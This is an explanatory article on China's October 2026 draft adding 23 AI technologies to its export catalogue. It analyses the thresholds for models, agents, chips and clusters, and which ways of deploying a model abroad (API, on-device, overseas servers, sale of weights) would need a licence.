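# China's 2026 draft AI export controls: open access to models, controlled transfer of the technology

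## What did China propose in October 2026?

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in artificial intelligence, to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the Catalogue). The two ministries maintain this public list of technologies that companies may not take out of the country, or may take out only with a licence. The Catalogue already included a few AI items, such as voice interfaces and recommendation software, but it had no entry for the large models behind chatbots, which Chinese companies have been selling abroad with growing success.

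China's commerce ministry and its partner ministry published the draft as Announcement No. 48 of 2026 (商务部, 2026). They invited comments from 16 October to 15 November on the choice of technologies, the technical thresholds and the proposed exceptions. They also introduced an interim rule that applies immediately. Until the revised Catalogue takes effect, companies must register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance.

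The 23 AI technologies concern large models, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), computing clusters (linked machines used to train and run models) and information processing. Another 12 cover the making of polysilicon, wafers and cells for solar power. The remaining five are biomedical and cover cell and gene therapy, small nucleic acid drugs and disease-causing microorganisms.

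A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the draft the same day in a written Q&A, which state television's news service published as 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Under the draft, companies could not export 14 of the 40 technologies and would need a licence to export the other 26. These totals cover all three fields, and the 14 include non-AI technologies such as the production of perovskite solar cells. The spokesperson's example of a prohibited AI technology was software that uses AI to write malicious code and keep changing it. AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities would need a licence. The proposed AI bans also include the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and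 PV for export controls* (2026).

Only the registration duty is in force so far; these bans and licence requirements are not. The spokesperson's answers in the Q&A are good evidence of how the ministry reads its own draft, but they are not rules, and the final text could differ from them.

It is unclear when the new Catalogue will be finalized. The ministries published the draft of the 2023 revision on 30 December 2022 and the final version a year later. The 2025 revision took about six and a half months from draft to final version. If this revision takes a similar amount of time, the new Catalogue would be published between spring and autumn 2027, though two cases are limited evidence for a forecast. Companies may not get a grace period, since the 2025 changes took effect on the day of publication.

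### The Catalogue and the law behind it

The ministries' authority comes from Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, under which the commerce ministry, with other departments, draws up and adjusts the list of technologies whose export the state bans or restricts. China's legislature revised the law on 27 December 2025, effective 1 March 2026. Wei (2025), in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)*, compares the old and new texts. Article 1 now includes safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests among the law's purposes. The old version referred to opening up, trade order and the rights of traders.

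The cabinet's regulations on technology trade, 国务院's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), rank below the law and were most recently amended in 2020. Article 5 permits the import and export of technology unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. The Catalogue lists the exceptions, which creates three legal classes of technology. The commerce ministry described these classes in a July 2025 Q&A, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, in *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). Exporters may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can freely export any technology the Catalogue leaves out, but must still register the contract.

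The list covers a wide range of technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, has 23 prohibited entries and 109 restricted ones. The prohibited entries include the making of Xuan paper, which is used for calligraphy, the acupuncture points for anaesthesia in skull surgery, and the encryption of satellite signals. Each entry has a name and a set of "control points" that define exactly what it covers, often with a number such as a temperature or a processing speed.

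Each entry also has a code. The first two digits give the year the technology joined the list, the next two the industry, and the last two a running number. The final letter is J for prohibited (*jinzhi*) or X for restricted (*xianzhi*). *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine's guide to the proposals, gives 266505X as one of the October draft's codes for AI agents. This stands for 2026, software and information services, item five, licence required.

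The ministries decide whether a technology is banned (J) or restricted (X), and the Catalogue's principles offer little guidance on which to choose. The principles list the same grounds for both: national security, public interest, public morality, health, the environment and treaty duties.

### Why this is not the dual-use regime

News reports call the October proposals "export controls", which is fair in ordinary English but can mislead, because Chinese law uses that name for a separate system. That system rests on the Export Control Law of 2020 and deals mainly with dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. CSET counts the Catalogue and two dual-use lists as the three main documents of Chinese export control. The two systems also have separate permits, which JETRO, Japan's trade promotion body, compared in *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025).

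The notice of the July 2025 revision, 商务部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), places technology that counts as dual-use under the export-control regime. Announcement No. 48, by contrast, cites only the Foreign Trade Law and the technology trade regulations as its basis.

This matters for AI because the two systems cover different activities. A study by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network describes the Export Control Law as covering re-export, transit and related services to foreigners as well as plain export. The regulations behind the Catalogue apply more narrowly, when a technology moves from inside China to outside it. Much of the argument over the October draft is about whether such a move has taken place.

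### AI in the Catalogue before 2026

The ministries first issued the Catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. The August 2020 revision was the first to include recognisable AI technologies. One new item was "personalized information push service technology", in CSET's translation, meaning software that learns a user's tastes from large amounts of data and picks what to show next. The Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business, and observers widely linked the item to TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The text names no company, but a sale that transferred the algorithm to an American buyer would now have needed a licence from Beijing.

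Another item of the same period covered AI "interactive interface" technology, including speech recognition, microphone arrays and voice wake-up. Read literally, it covered much of what any maker of smart speakers does. In the draft of December 2022, the ministries limited the item to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages. The law firm Akin reported in *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the Catalogs* (2022) that companies in China saw this change as a loosening. The final version of December 2023 kept the narrower wording. It also kept the recommendation item, with a control point that lists its parts, from learning preferences to the large-scale computing behind the recommendations.

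The ministries' July 2025 changes did not affect AI. They deleted three entries on building technology, added one on battery cathode materials and extended one on metals to cover lithium extraction. The 40 additions proposed in October 2026 are a big step by comparison.

Just before the October draft, the few items that named AI or plainly described it were tied to particular products (language interfaces, the automatic grading of exam papers and recommendation), and all were in the restricted class. Some of the draft's security items have precedents in the Catalogue. A 2020 entry that does not mention AI already restricts "vulnerability discovery and mining technology" and the writing and injection of malicious code. The draft would keep the AI version of vulnerability hunting in the restricted class. For malicious code, it would replace the licence requirement with a ban where AI does the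 writing and injection.

### Moving a technology and selling the use of it

Technology export, in Article 2 of the regulations, means transferring technology from inside China to abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Suppose a soy sauce maker in Guangdong ships bottles to Malaysia. That is an export of goods. If the company instead sells a Malaysian firm its recipe and teaches the staff how to run the fermentation, it has exported technology, even if not one bottle crosses the border. It would also have exported technology by putting the recipe into a joint venture as its share of the capital, because investment counts as well as sale. The ministry's Q&A relies on the same distinction when it says that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. (Solar power is a partial exception, since there the draft also covers key equipment that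 embodies a listed technology.)

Separating a product from the technology behind it is harder with software, and harder still with AI models. A large model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its developer, while someone who only uses the model gets its answers but not the weights.

For a bank in Kuala Lumpur that wants a Chinese model to check loan applications, the cheapest way to start is through an API, an interface that lets the bank's software send each application over the internet to the developer's servers in China. The model runs there and the bank receives the result. If the bank has no programmers to spare, it can instead buy software as a service (SaaS), where its loan officers log in to a finished checking program in a web browser and the provider runs both the program and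 the model. Either way, the bank depends from day to day on the developer, which can change the model, raise the price or cut the bank off.

A bank may object to that, and even more to sending its customers' financial data to another country, so it may ask for the model itself. In overseas local deployment, the developer supplies the weights and the bank's engineers install them in the bank's own data centre. Loan files stay there, and the system keeps working if the connection to China fails. The developer, however, gives up a good deal of control. A contract can forbid the bank to copy the weights or retrain the model, but the developer can no longer enforce it simply by closing the bank's account.

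In the soy sauce analogy, the API customer buys bottles, while the bank with the weights has something close to the recipe. The weights let the bank run the model but don't show how the developer made it, and the training data and methods can stay in China. For most purposes, though, the weights are the valuable part, and they fit on a few disks.

The draft sets thresholds for the models it would restrict and excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The bank's choice matters when the model is restricted and its weights are unpublished. 荣 describes the local deployments that the controls would cover in the same way.

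The regulations alone do not settle whether providing API access to a restricted model counts as a technology transfer. Article 2 lists as transfers assigning a patent or the right to apply for one, licensing a patent, handing over technical secrets, providing "technical services", and other forms of transfer. A lawyer could argue that routinely answering a foreign bank's questions with a restricted model is a technical service. Reporters asked the ministry which ways of taking a model abroad would count as technology export.

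According to the text from CCTV News (央视新闻), the spokesperson said export controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. They therefore cover installing the technology on machines overseas, but not offering a restricted model to foreign customers through an API, an app, a website or SaaS.

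## Which AI models and technologies would be controlled?

The distinction between transferring technology and selling access matters to a Chinese company only if the technology is on the list. In a Q&A published in full by the financial news site 华尔街见闻 as *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that most of the new entries have specific technical thresholds, so companies should be able to tell whether their technology is covered.

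Annex 1 of 商务部's announcement gives the names and thresholds of the 23 AI technologies. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an AI website's explainer, gives several entries with their codes and some of the Chinese wording, and 荣 gives more of the thresholds. The table combines these two sources with entries named by Global Times. It has fewer than 23 rows because the sources group some technologies together and omit others.

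| Group | Technology | Class | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service (266501J) | Prohibited | None; any size |
| Large models | Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Restricted | None; any size |
| Large models | Core technology of the most powerful models (266504X) | Restricted | 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten place |
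| Agents | High-performance agents (266505X) | Restricted | Tests of planning, cooperation, tool use or fast decisions |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The same tests, plus the sensitive use |
| Chips | Design of AI processors (266506X) | Restricted | 14 nanometres or below; advanced packaging |
| Chips | Design of flash and other memory chips | Restricted | Advanced manufacturing, stacking or bonding |
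| Clusters | Technology for linking and running very large clusters (266507X) | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator cards |
| Information processing | AI information processing; voiceprint recognition | Restricted | No threshold reported |

### Models trained on sensitive data

The draft would bar a developer from exporting a large model that it had trained on China's core data and then offered as a service. If it had trained the model on important data instead, it would need a licence to export it. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, points out that the size of the model makes no difference.

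Both terms come from the Data Security Law of 2021. The law grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would result if it were altered, destroyed, leaked or misused. Article 21 gives the strictest protection to "national core data", which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests.

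The law has no general definition of important data. Under it, a national coordinating body oversees a catalogue of important data, and each region and government department lists the important data in its own field. Cabinet regulations in force since January 2025 define important data as data from a particular field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. The draft's phrase, literally "our country's core data", differs slightly from the law's, but the law is the obvious place to look for its meaning.

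Suppose a power company trains a 7-billion-parameter model on detailed records of the national grid to predict faults. The model could run on a single good graphics card and would not be among the world's best. But if the authorities class the grid records as core data, the company could not export the model at all, while the maker of China's strongest general chatbot could still apply for a licence. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher, told Global Times that "core large models" are in the prohibited class and "important large models" in the restricted one. This wording is confusing because "core" and "important" describe the data in the draft, not the model.

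It is reasonable to ignore a model's size because models can memorise parts of their training data, and anyone who holds the weights can spend as long as they like trying to extract that data. A small model trained on power grid records may be a bigger security problem than a huge one trained on novels and web forums.

The rule is harder to apply to general models, whose developers gather trillions of words from the web and from data suppliers. None of these accounts of the annex mentions a minimum share of sensitive data, so, read literally, the rule could put a whole model in the restricted class because of a few important records. A developer that has documented its sources well can manage that risk, but one that bought its data in bulk may struggle to show that its model was not trained on sensitive data.

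### Models above a certain size or rank

Models trained on ordinary data can still need a licence if they are powerful enough. The draft has three tests for this, and meeting any one of them is sufficient:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train the model, a figure that American rules have also used.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
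- The model has reached a "globally leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten at the time of export.

According to 荣, the entry covers the "core technology" of such models. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes the entry as large-model development, so it probably covers training methods as well as weights.

The first two tests overlap less than they seem to. Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a model with a simple formula:

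training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per active parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards, for a total of about six.

The word "active" matters because a sparse model's total size can be many times its active size. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, whereas a sparse model divides most of its parameters into specialised blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. The examples below show how this affects the tests, assuming that each developer trains on 40 trillion tokens.

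| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training operations | Over the compute line? | Over the parameter line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sparse model | 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Mid-sized dense model | 400 billion | 400 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Just under | No |
| Large dense model | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Training the sparse model takes about an eighth of the 10²⁶ operations set as the first threshold, but its total parameter count puts it in the restricted class. With 50 billion active parameters, it would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, more than eight times as many as in the example.

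The parameter test adds very little for dense models. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters passes 10²⁶ operations after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of the text assumed here. The test matters for sparse models, which suit Chinese developers because they have trouble buying the best chips and a sparse model needs only a fraction of the computing of a dense model the same size. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a business news report, mentions only the 2-trillion-parameter threshold in its summary, which is reasonable because that threshold will probably affect the most Chinese models in the near future.

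The formula only estimates the main training run. It leaves out failed runs, experiments and later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from grades on its answers. A company close to the threshold would want to know whether those count.

The ranking test is much vaguer. Token Runner cites a note in the annex that defines the top ten by "mainstream public evaluations". Reuters, as relayed by EconoTimes, reports that the rankings concern performance, use or efficiency, and that the draft does not identify which ones qualify. A cheap model with middling abilities could be among the ten most used in the world, and a small one could do very well on ability per unit of cost. If every well-known ranking counted, the test could cover dozens of models, including some that no expert would call leading. If the ministries meant only one or two general performance rankings, it might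 cover a handful of Chinese models at most.

### Which current models meet the tests?

The ministry has not named any models, and Token Runner declined to guess. 荣 applies the tests and puts three models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba and ERNIE 5.0 from Baidu. The magazine article gives neither their exact sizes nor a source, so its classification could be wrong for a model near the threshold.

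荣 reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, a fifth below the threshold, but also places it in the global top ten, without saying on which ranking. If that placement is right, the ranking test would put the model's core technology in the restricted class regardless of its size and training compute.

Technology that meets a test does not always need a licence, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. DeepSeek has published the full weights of V4-Pro, and 荣 expects the draft to have no real effect on that model or on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Baidu could not rely on the exclusion for ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, so of the four models it is the one whose weights would most clearly need a licence to leave China.

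### How well would fixed numbers and rankings work?

Fixed thresholds let a developer check in advance whether a model will exceed them, because the developer chooses the number of parameters before training starts and can estimate the computing fairly well. This certainty is useful to business, but it also makes the rule easy to design around. A developer that hopes to install a model in the data centre of a bank in Kuala Lumpur, for example, can build one with 1.9 trillion parameters and stay under the parameter threshold. Developers can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, to carry over some of the larger model's abilities while staying well below both thresholds.

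Because the numbers are fixed, the entry would also cover more models as they grow, even if the ministries never tighten it. Suppose a developer's biggest training run today takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that figure quadruples every year. It would pass 10²⁶ in about eighteen months. A model of that size may be quite ordinary by then, but the developer would still need a licence to export it.

The ministry says it will keep adjusting the list. In the Q&A carried by 华尔街见闻, the spokesperson promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. But the shortest gap so far between final versions of the Catalogue was about nineteen months, which is a long time in AI. The ministry did react faster while preparing this draft. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm who joined the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that the control points of some AI entries had kept changing to follow the industry since the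 first version a few months earlier. If the control points needed updating within months during the drafting, they will presumably need it again soon after they take effect.

A ranking limits each list to ten models, however large models become, and a model that falls behind drops out without any action by the ministries. A ranking can also include a small but very capable model that neither number would cover. However, a developer cannot know its rank in advance, because the rank depends on what its competitors release.

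Suppose the developer signs a contract with the bank in March, when its model ranks fourteenth in the world, and plans to deliver the weights in June. In May it publishes an improved version that ranks eighth, and it now needs a licence for a delivery it has already promised. Conversely, a model ranked eighth at signing may be eleventh by June because three rivals have released better models, and the licence requirement would disappear. The annex's note settles which date counts, but the parties need to know when they sign whether the delivery will require a licence. They would probably have to make such contracts conditional on getting one.

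A model that nobody has publicly evaluated cannot appear in a public ranking. An unreleased model below both numerical thresholds would therefore seem to fall outside the entry, however capable it was, and a company could keep a model out of the top ten by not submitting it for evaluation.

Combining the tests fixes some of these weaknesses but makes others worse. The rankings cover strong models that are too small for the numerical tests. However, because meeting one test is enough for a model to be restricted, a model above 2 trillion parameters would remain restricted long after it fell out of every top ten. Only smaller models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could become unrestricted when others overtake them in the rankings.

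### Agents

The tests for agents measure what the system can do. 荣 describes two ways for an agent to qualify as high-performance. In the first, it needs to pass only one of these tests:

- **Planning:** it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and a success rate of at least 90% on the subtasks.
- **Cooperation:** at least 60 agents can work together at once, finish within twice the time of a single agent and agree at least 85% of the time.
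- **Tool use:** it can call on at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeed at least 90% of the time when it has to combine three or more.

An agent can meet the planning test and still be too unreliable for most customers to leave alone with a long job. If it succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will complete all 20 without a mistake only about once in eight attempts. To finish the whole chain half the time, it would need a success rate of nearly 97% per subtask. 荣 thinks the test could cover the workplace agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu if those companies transferred the technology abroad or installed it there.

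Success rates also depend heavily on the task. An agent that nearly always succeeds at booking a business trip may fail half the time at repairing a database. 荣 mentions no standard set of tasks for measuring the planning and tool-use percentages. Without one, a company and an official could both report honestly, yet the company's figure could fall below the threshold and the official's above it.

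The other way to qualify is for agents that make fast decisions in changing situations, and these must meet every condition. An agent must plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least 10 agents at once. It must also control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of human players on a standard game benchmark. 荣 sees this as aimed at military uses. Directing many units quickly in a battle game resembles directing drones.

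The same conditions may cover some entertainment technology. Tencent, NetEase and a smaller company, 启元世界, have built game-playing systems that, according to 荣, outperform 99% of top human players in games such as *StarCraft II*. The companies could keep selling the games abroad, but they might need a licence to export the decision-making engine behind the computer opponents.

The draft restricts the export of agents that meet the threshold, and prohibits it if their special or main use is in critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. The performance tests are the same for both classes. For example, a company could apply for a licence to export a general agent for planning repairs, but if it rebuilt that agent mainly to run China's electricity network, it could not export the new version.

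Under this wording, the ban would not cover an agent below the performance threshold even if the army used it every day, though other laws may well prevent its export. Nor would it cover a general office agent just because a ministry had bought a few thousand subscriptions, since government work would not be the agent's main use. The difficult cases will be agents with one code base and many customers, where a company could argue about which use is the "main" one.

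### Chips and computing clusters

None of the chip and cluster entries in these accounts is in the prohibited class. According to Token Runner, the entry on AI processors covers designs for manufacture at 14 nanometres or below, as well as advanced packaging. The nanometre figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser and usually faster chips. Advanced packaging joins several chips into one unit, either side by side on a shared base (2.5-dimensional) or stacked (three-dimensional). Global Times also lists the design of three-dimensional flash memory, which stores data in stacked layers.

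This threshold is much lower than the one for models. The world's leading manufacturers reached 14 nanometres more than a decade ago, so the entry would cover designs that are several generations old. 荣 also considers the threshold low, and names HiSilicon (Huawei's chip design company), Cambricon, Horizon Robotics and the memory maker CXMT among the companies that could no longer freely transfer their designs and intellectual property abroad. 荣 thinks the purpose is to stop foreign investors from using joint ventures to obtain Chinese chip technology. The companies could still sell finished chips abroad, because those are products.

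The cluster entry applies to systems with more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the specialised processors that do most of the computation in AI training. It covers fast connections between chips and between machines, methods for scheduling the traffic among them, ways of combining different kinds of chip, and fault tolerance, which keeps a training run going when parts break down. Without fault tolerance, a company would have to start again after each failure and would never finish training a large model. If each card fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 will lose one about every four and a half hours.

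The threshold for clusters is roughly consistent with the one for training compute. If each of 10,000 cards sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the cluster would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The entry therefore starts at about the size needed to train a restricted model within a year.

According to 荣, a Chinese company would need a licence to export the complete hardware and software plan for a computing centre of this size to the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to sell a foreign company the source code or copyright of the software that manages such a cluster. A centre with 2,000 cards, for example, would be below the threshold, but the design of its chips could still be a restricted technology.

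### Information processing

Much less is known about the information-processing group. Global Times lists AI information processing and voiceprint recognition as restricted but gives no thresholds for either. Voiceprint recognition identifies people by their voices, so banks can use it to verify callers and police can use it to identify speakers on recordings. It differs from the speech recognition already in the Catalogue, which works out what a person said.

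The AI additions also include cybersecurity technologies for writing malicious code and finding software vulnerabilities. Their inclusion is part of what the ministry, according to AsiaOne, described as an effort to prevent misuse.

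## Which ways of offering a Chinese model abroad would need permission?

A developer would need a licence to install a restricted model overseas, but not to offer it there through an API, an app, a website or SaaS. This is because the ministry's test, in the text from 央视新闻, is whether restricted technology moves out of China.

The spokesperson also said that a developer that puts the model on its own overseas cloud, or somewhere else where the risk is "relatively controllable", may qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry says this licence takes effect almost as soon as the exporter files. According to the same answer, "lightweight" deployment on the customer's own devices is outside the controls. The Chinese wording adds "and the like" to both the controllable settings and the exempt uses, so neither list is complete.

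Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants to sell an unpublished model to the bank in Kuala Lumpur that checks loan applications. The model has 2.1 trillion parameters and was trained on ordinary data, so it is in the restricted class only because of its size. 荣 places Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 in roughly the same position.

| Mode | What crosses the border | Who controls the machine that runs the model | Treatment |
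|---|---|---|---|
| API, servers in China | Loan files go in, answers come out | Developer | Outside the controls |
| App or website, servers in China | The same, plus code for the screens | Developer | Outside |
| SaaS, servers in China | The same as for a website | Developer | Outside |
| Lightweight on-device deployment | Compressed weights and a program to run them | Bank | Outside |
| Developer's own servers in Singapore | Full weights and the software to run them | Developer | Inside, but may get an automatic licence |
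| Bank's own servers | Full weights and the software to run them | Bank | Inside; licence needed |
| Sale of the weights with engineers' help | Full weights, rights and training know-how | Bank | Inside; licence needed |

The spokesperson did not discuss this kind of sale. How it is treated follows from the technology trade regulations, which count both assignments and technical services as transfers.

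### Using the model while it stays in China

With an API, only the bank's requests and the model's assessments cross the border. The weights stay on the developer's machines in Hangzhou.

The traffic is tiny compared with the model. Suppose the bank sends 10,000 applications a month, each about 20 kilobytes, and gets back 3 kilobytes of text for each. That is 230 megabytes a month in total. The weights, stored at one byte per parameter, take up 2.1 terabytes, so the bank's traffic would take about 760 years to match that. Most of the traffic goes into China, so Malaysian regulators may have more reason to worry about it than Chinese ones.

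Apps and websites also run some Chinese-made software abroad. When a loan officer opens the developer's website, the browser downloads code that displays the page and handles the buttons, and an app stores a similar program on the phone. The draft would not restrict this software, because the model still runs on the developer's servers.

With SaaS, the developer also keeps the loan-checking program, including the instructions to the model and the rules for flagging doubtful cases, on its own servers. An API customer has to build that program itself. The bank therefore gets a more finished service from SaaS without receiving any more of the technology.

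Under the ministry's test, clearly none of these cases would need permission as long as the servers are in China, because the developer does not hand over the model. A customer could still learn something from the model's answers and could even use them for distillation, which the spokesperson did not address.

ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) makes the same distinction about DeepSeek, which completed a registration in October for open release and overseas licensing. The registration was not what first allowed DeepSeek to serve people outside China, who were already using its models.

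### Small models on the customer's own devices

The on-device exemption is harder to reconcile with the test. Suppose the bank's loan officers visit villages with no phone signal and want a model that works offline. The developer makes a small version, which the officers install and run entirely on their phones. The weights are now outside China, and a competent engineer could copy them off a phone. The developer could not get them back.

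These would not be the original model's weights, however. A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory might have half of it free. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, 6 gigabytes can hold 12 billion parameters. The original has 175 times as many and would take up more than a terabyte even at four bits each. Storing the numbers less precisely is therefore not enough, and the developer has to cut out most of the parameters or, more likely, train a much smaller model on the original's outputs.

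A model with 12 billion parameters is far below the size threshold, and training it would normally take far less than 10²⁶ operations. It would be restricted technology only if it ranked in the world's top ten on some measure or its training data were sensitive. On that view, the test and the exemption give the same result, because sending the weights abroad would not transfer restricted technology.

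If that were all, though, the exemption would be unnecessary, because companies can export unrestricted models freely anyway. The spokesperson referred specifically to companies using restricted large models to offer on-device deployment. The most sensible reading is that the ministry wanted to reassure developers that a small model made from a restricted one is not automatically restricted.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the entry on important data, which applies to models of any size. Suppose a Chinese company trains a 7-billion-parameter model on port records that the authorities class as important data, and a foreign shipping firm wants to install the model on its laptops. The model is in the restricted class, and a laptop is a device. Taken literally, the spokesperson's answer would let the company send the weights abroad without a licence, even though they may contain some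 of the port records. The ministries are very unlikely to intend this.

The spokesperson also gave no number for "lightweight", and the ministry has yet to set an upper limit. The exemption makes good sense for phones, but the limit matters because a workstation under a desk at the bank could hold a much larger model. With 512 gigabytes of memory, it could fit about a trillion parameters at four bits each, and a model of that size could well be in the global top ten.

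### The developer's own servers in Singapore

The bank in Kuala Lumpur may decide that the phone model is too weak and that China is too far away to send its loan files. The developer offers to run the full model on its own servers in Singapore. It copies the 2.1 terabytes of weights there, along with the software that loads them and handles requests. The bank then connects to Singapore instead of Hangzhou, and its staff may not notice any difference.

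The ministry considers this a technology export because a restricted model that was only in China is now also in Singapore, even though the developer still owns the model and has not given anyone else a copy. Chinese regulators had been moving in this direction before the draft. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘夏艺, 蒋睿馨, 时悦 et al., 2026), an April guide from the law firm Han Kun, reported that officials reviewing core AI technology were looking at more than changes of ownership.

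There are reasons to control such a move, since a Singapore court could order the developer to hand over the servers, and local staff could copy the files. But the developer keeps the passwords, decides who can enter the machine room, and can erase the weights if the arrangement goes wrong, which is presumably why the spokesperson described the risk as relatively controllable. The spokesperson said only that an automatic licence "may" apply, so owning the servers does not guarantee one.

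The example also shows that a developer can combine "API" and "own cloud", because an API is how the customer reaches the model and a cloud is where the model runs. If the bank calls the model in Singapore through an API, the developer needs a licence to put the weights there but, according to the spokesperson's answer, does not need one for each call. A company that advertises "API access only" may still be exporting technology by hosting the weights abroad.

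If the developer updates the model every month, it sends a new set of weights to Singapore every month. Each set looks like a new transfer of restricted technology, though the authorities could decide that one licence covers a series of versions.

The spokesperson also offered automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad. That concession matters more for the centre's technology than for the model's weights. About two dozen cards with 96 gigabytes of memory each could hold one copy of the Hangzhou model, so a service for a few banks would use far fewer cards than the draft's threshold of 10,000. A developer building a very large centre might be making two exports, one of the cluster technology and one of the weights.

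### The bank's own servers

The bank may prefer to have the model in its own data centre. The developer then licenses the model to the bank, sends the same 2.1 terabytes and software, and perhaps helps set them up.

The same thing crosses the border as in the Singapore case, but the bank now controls the machine. This is the simplest form of overseas local deployment, and the developer would need a licence. The spokesperson did not suggest that the licence would be automatic.

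Leasing the weights instead of selling them would not help the developer. The announcement gives automatic licences and similar concessions to exporters who license biomedical technology without giving up ownership, but offers no equivalent for AI.

The developer could try to keep control by encrypting the weights and supplying servers that decrypt them only inside a sealed part of the processor. The bank could then run the model without being able to read the weights. That might count as another setting where the risk is relatively controllable. The argument is reasonable, but the spokesperson's only example was the company's own cloud, which is quite different from a server on a customer's premises.

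Whether a developer needs a licence to offer a full-size model abroad depends first on whether the weights leave China and then on whether the developer still controls the machine. On-device deployment needs no licence, even though the weights leave China and the customer controls the machine.

### Selling the weights with engineers' help

In the last version of the deal, the bank buys the weights outright. Ten engineers from Hangzhou spend three months in Kuala Lumpur teaching the bank's staff to retrain the model on Malaysian loans and, later, to build its successor.

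The bank now gets knowledge that the weights alone do not contain, such as which mixture of training data worked, how to divide the model across thousands of processors, and what to do when training becomes unstable halfway through a run. Much of this may not be written down. The engineers carry it across the border in their heads and on their laptops, and it would help the bank make models that the developer has never seen.

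The restricted "core technology" probably includes training methods. If it does, the visit could need a licence even if the weights stayed in Hangzhou. A licence to install the weights might not cover the teaching, so the developer would be wise to describe both in its application.

A supplier can show a bank's loan officers how to enter an application without revealing anything about how to make a model. It reveals a great deal if it retrains the model in front of the bank's engineers and explains each step. Most projects fall between these two cases, because customers nearly always want a new system adjusted to their own data.

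The ministry has been more explicit about this in solar power. According to the spokesperson, companies often export key solar technology while exporting, installing, commissioning, improving or upgrading a production line, and a company that does these things must apply for a technology export licence. The spokesperson gave no such list for AI, but if commissioning a production line can transfer technology, three months of retraining a model can too.

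### Products made with a listed technology

The ministry's general principle for all three fields in the draft is that products made with a listed technology are not themselves controlled. These products include solar panels, as well as translations and loan assessments written by a restricted model.

玉渊谭天 begins its explanation of the API exemption by saying that people outside the technical world easily confuse exporting a technology with exporting a product. It adds that the controls target the act of exporting technology, not the technology itself. The Hangzhou model stays in the restricted class whether the bank uses it by API or installs it, but only installing it counts as exporting the technology.

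The principle is hard to apply to weights, because they are themselves a product. A developer makes them by applying its training methods to data, much as a factory makes panels by applying its process to silicon. If weights counted as products, developers could export any model and would need a licence only for the training methods. The spokesperson's answer on local deployment rules that out, since it treats a restricted model installed abroad as a technology export.

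A model's answers, by contrast, are products. Small on-device models seem to be products too, since a developer makes them with a restricted model, and this may be the best justification for exempting them. But the ministry has not given that justification, which also does not explain why a large model trained on a restricted model's outputs should be treated differently from a small one.

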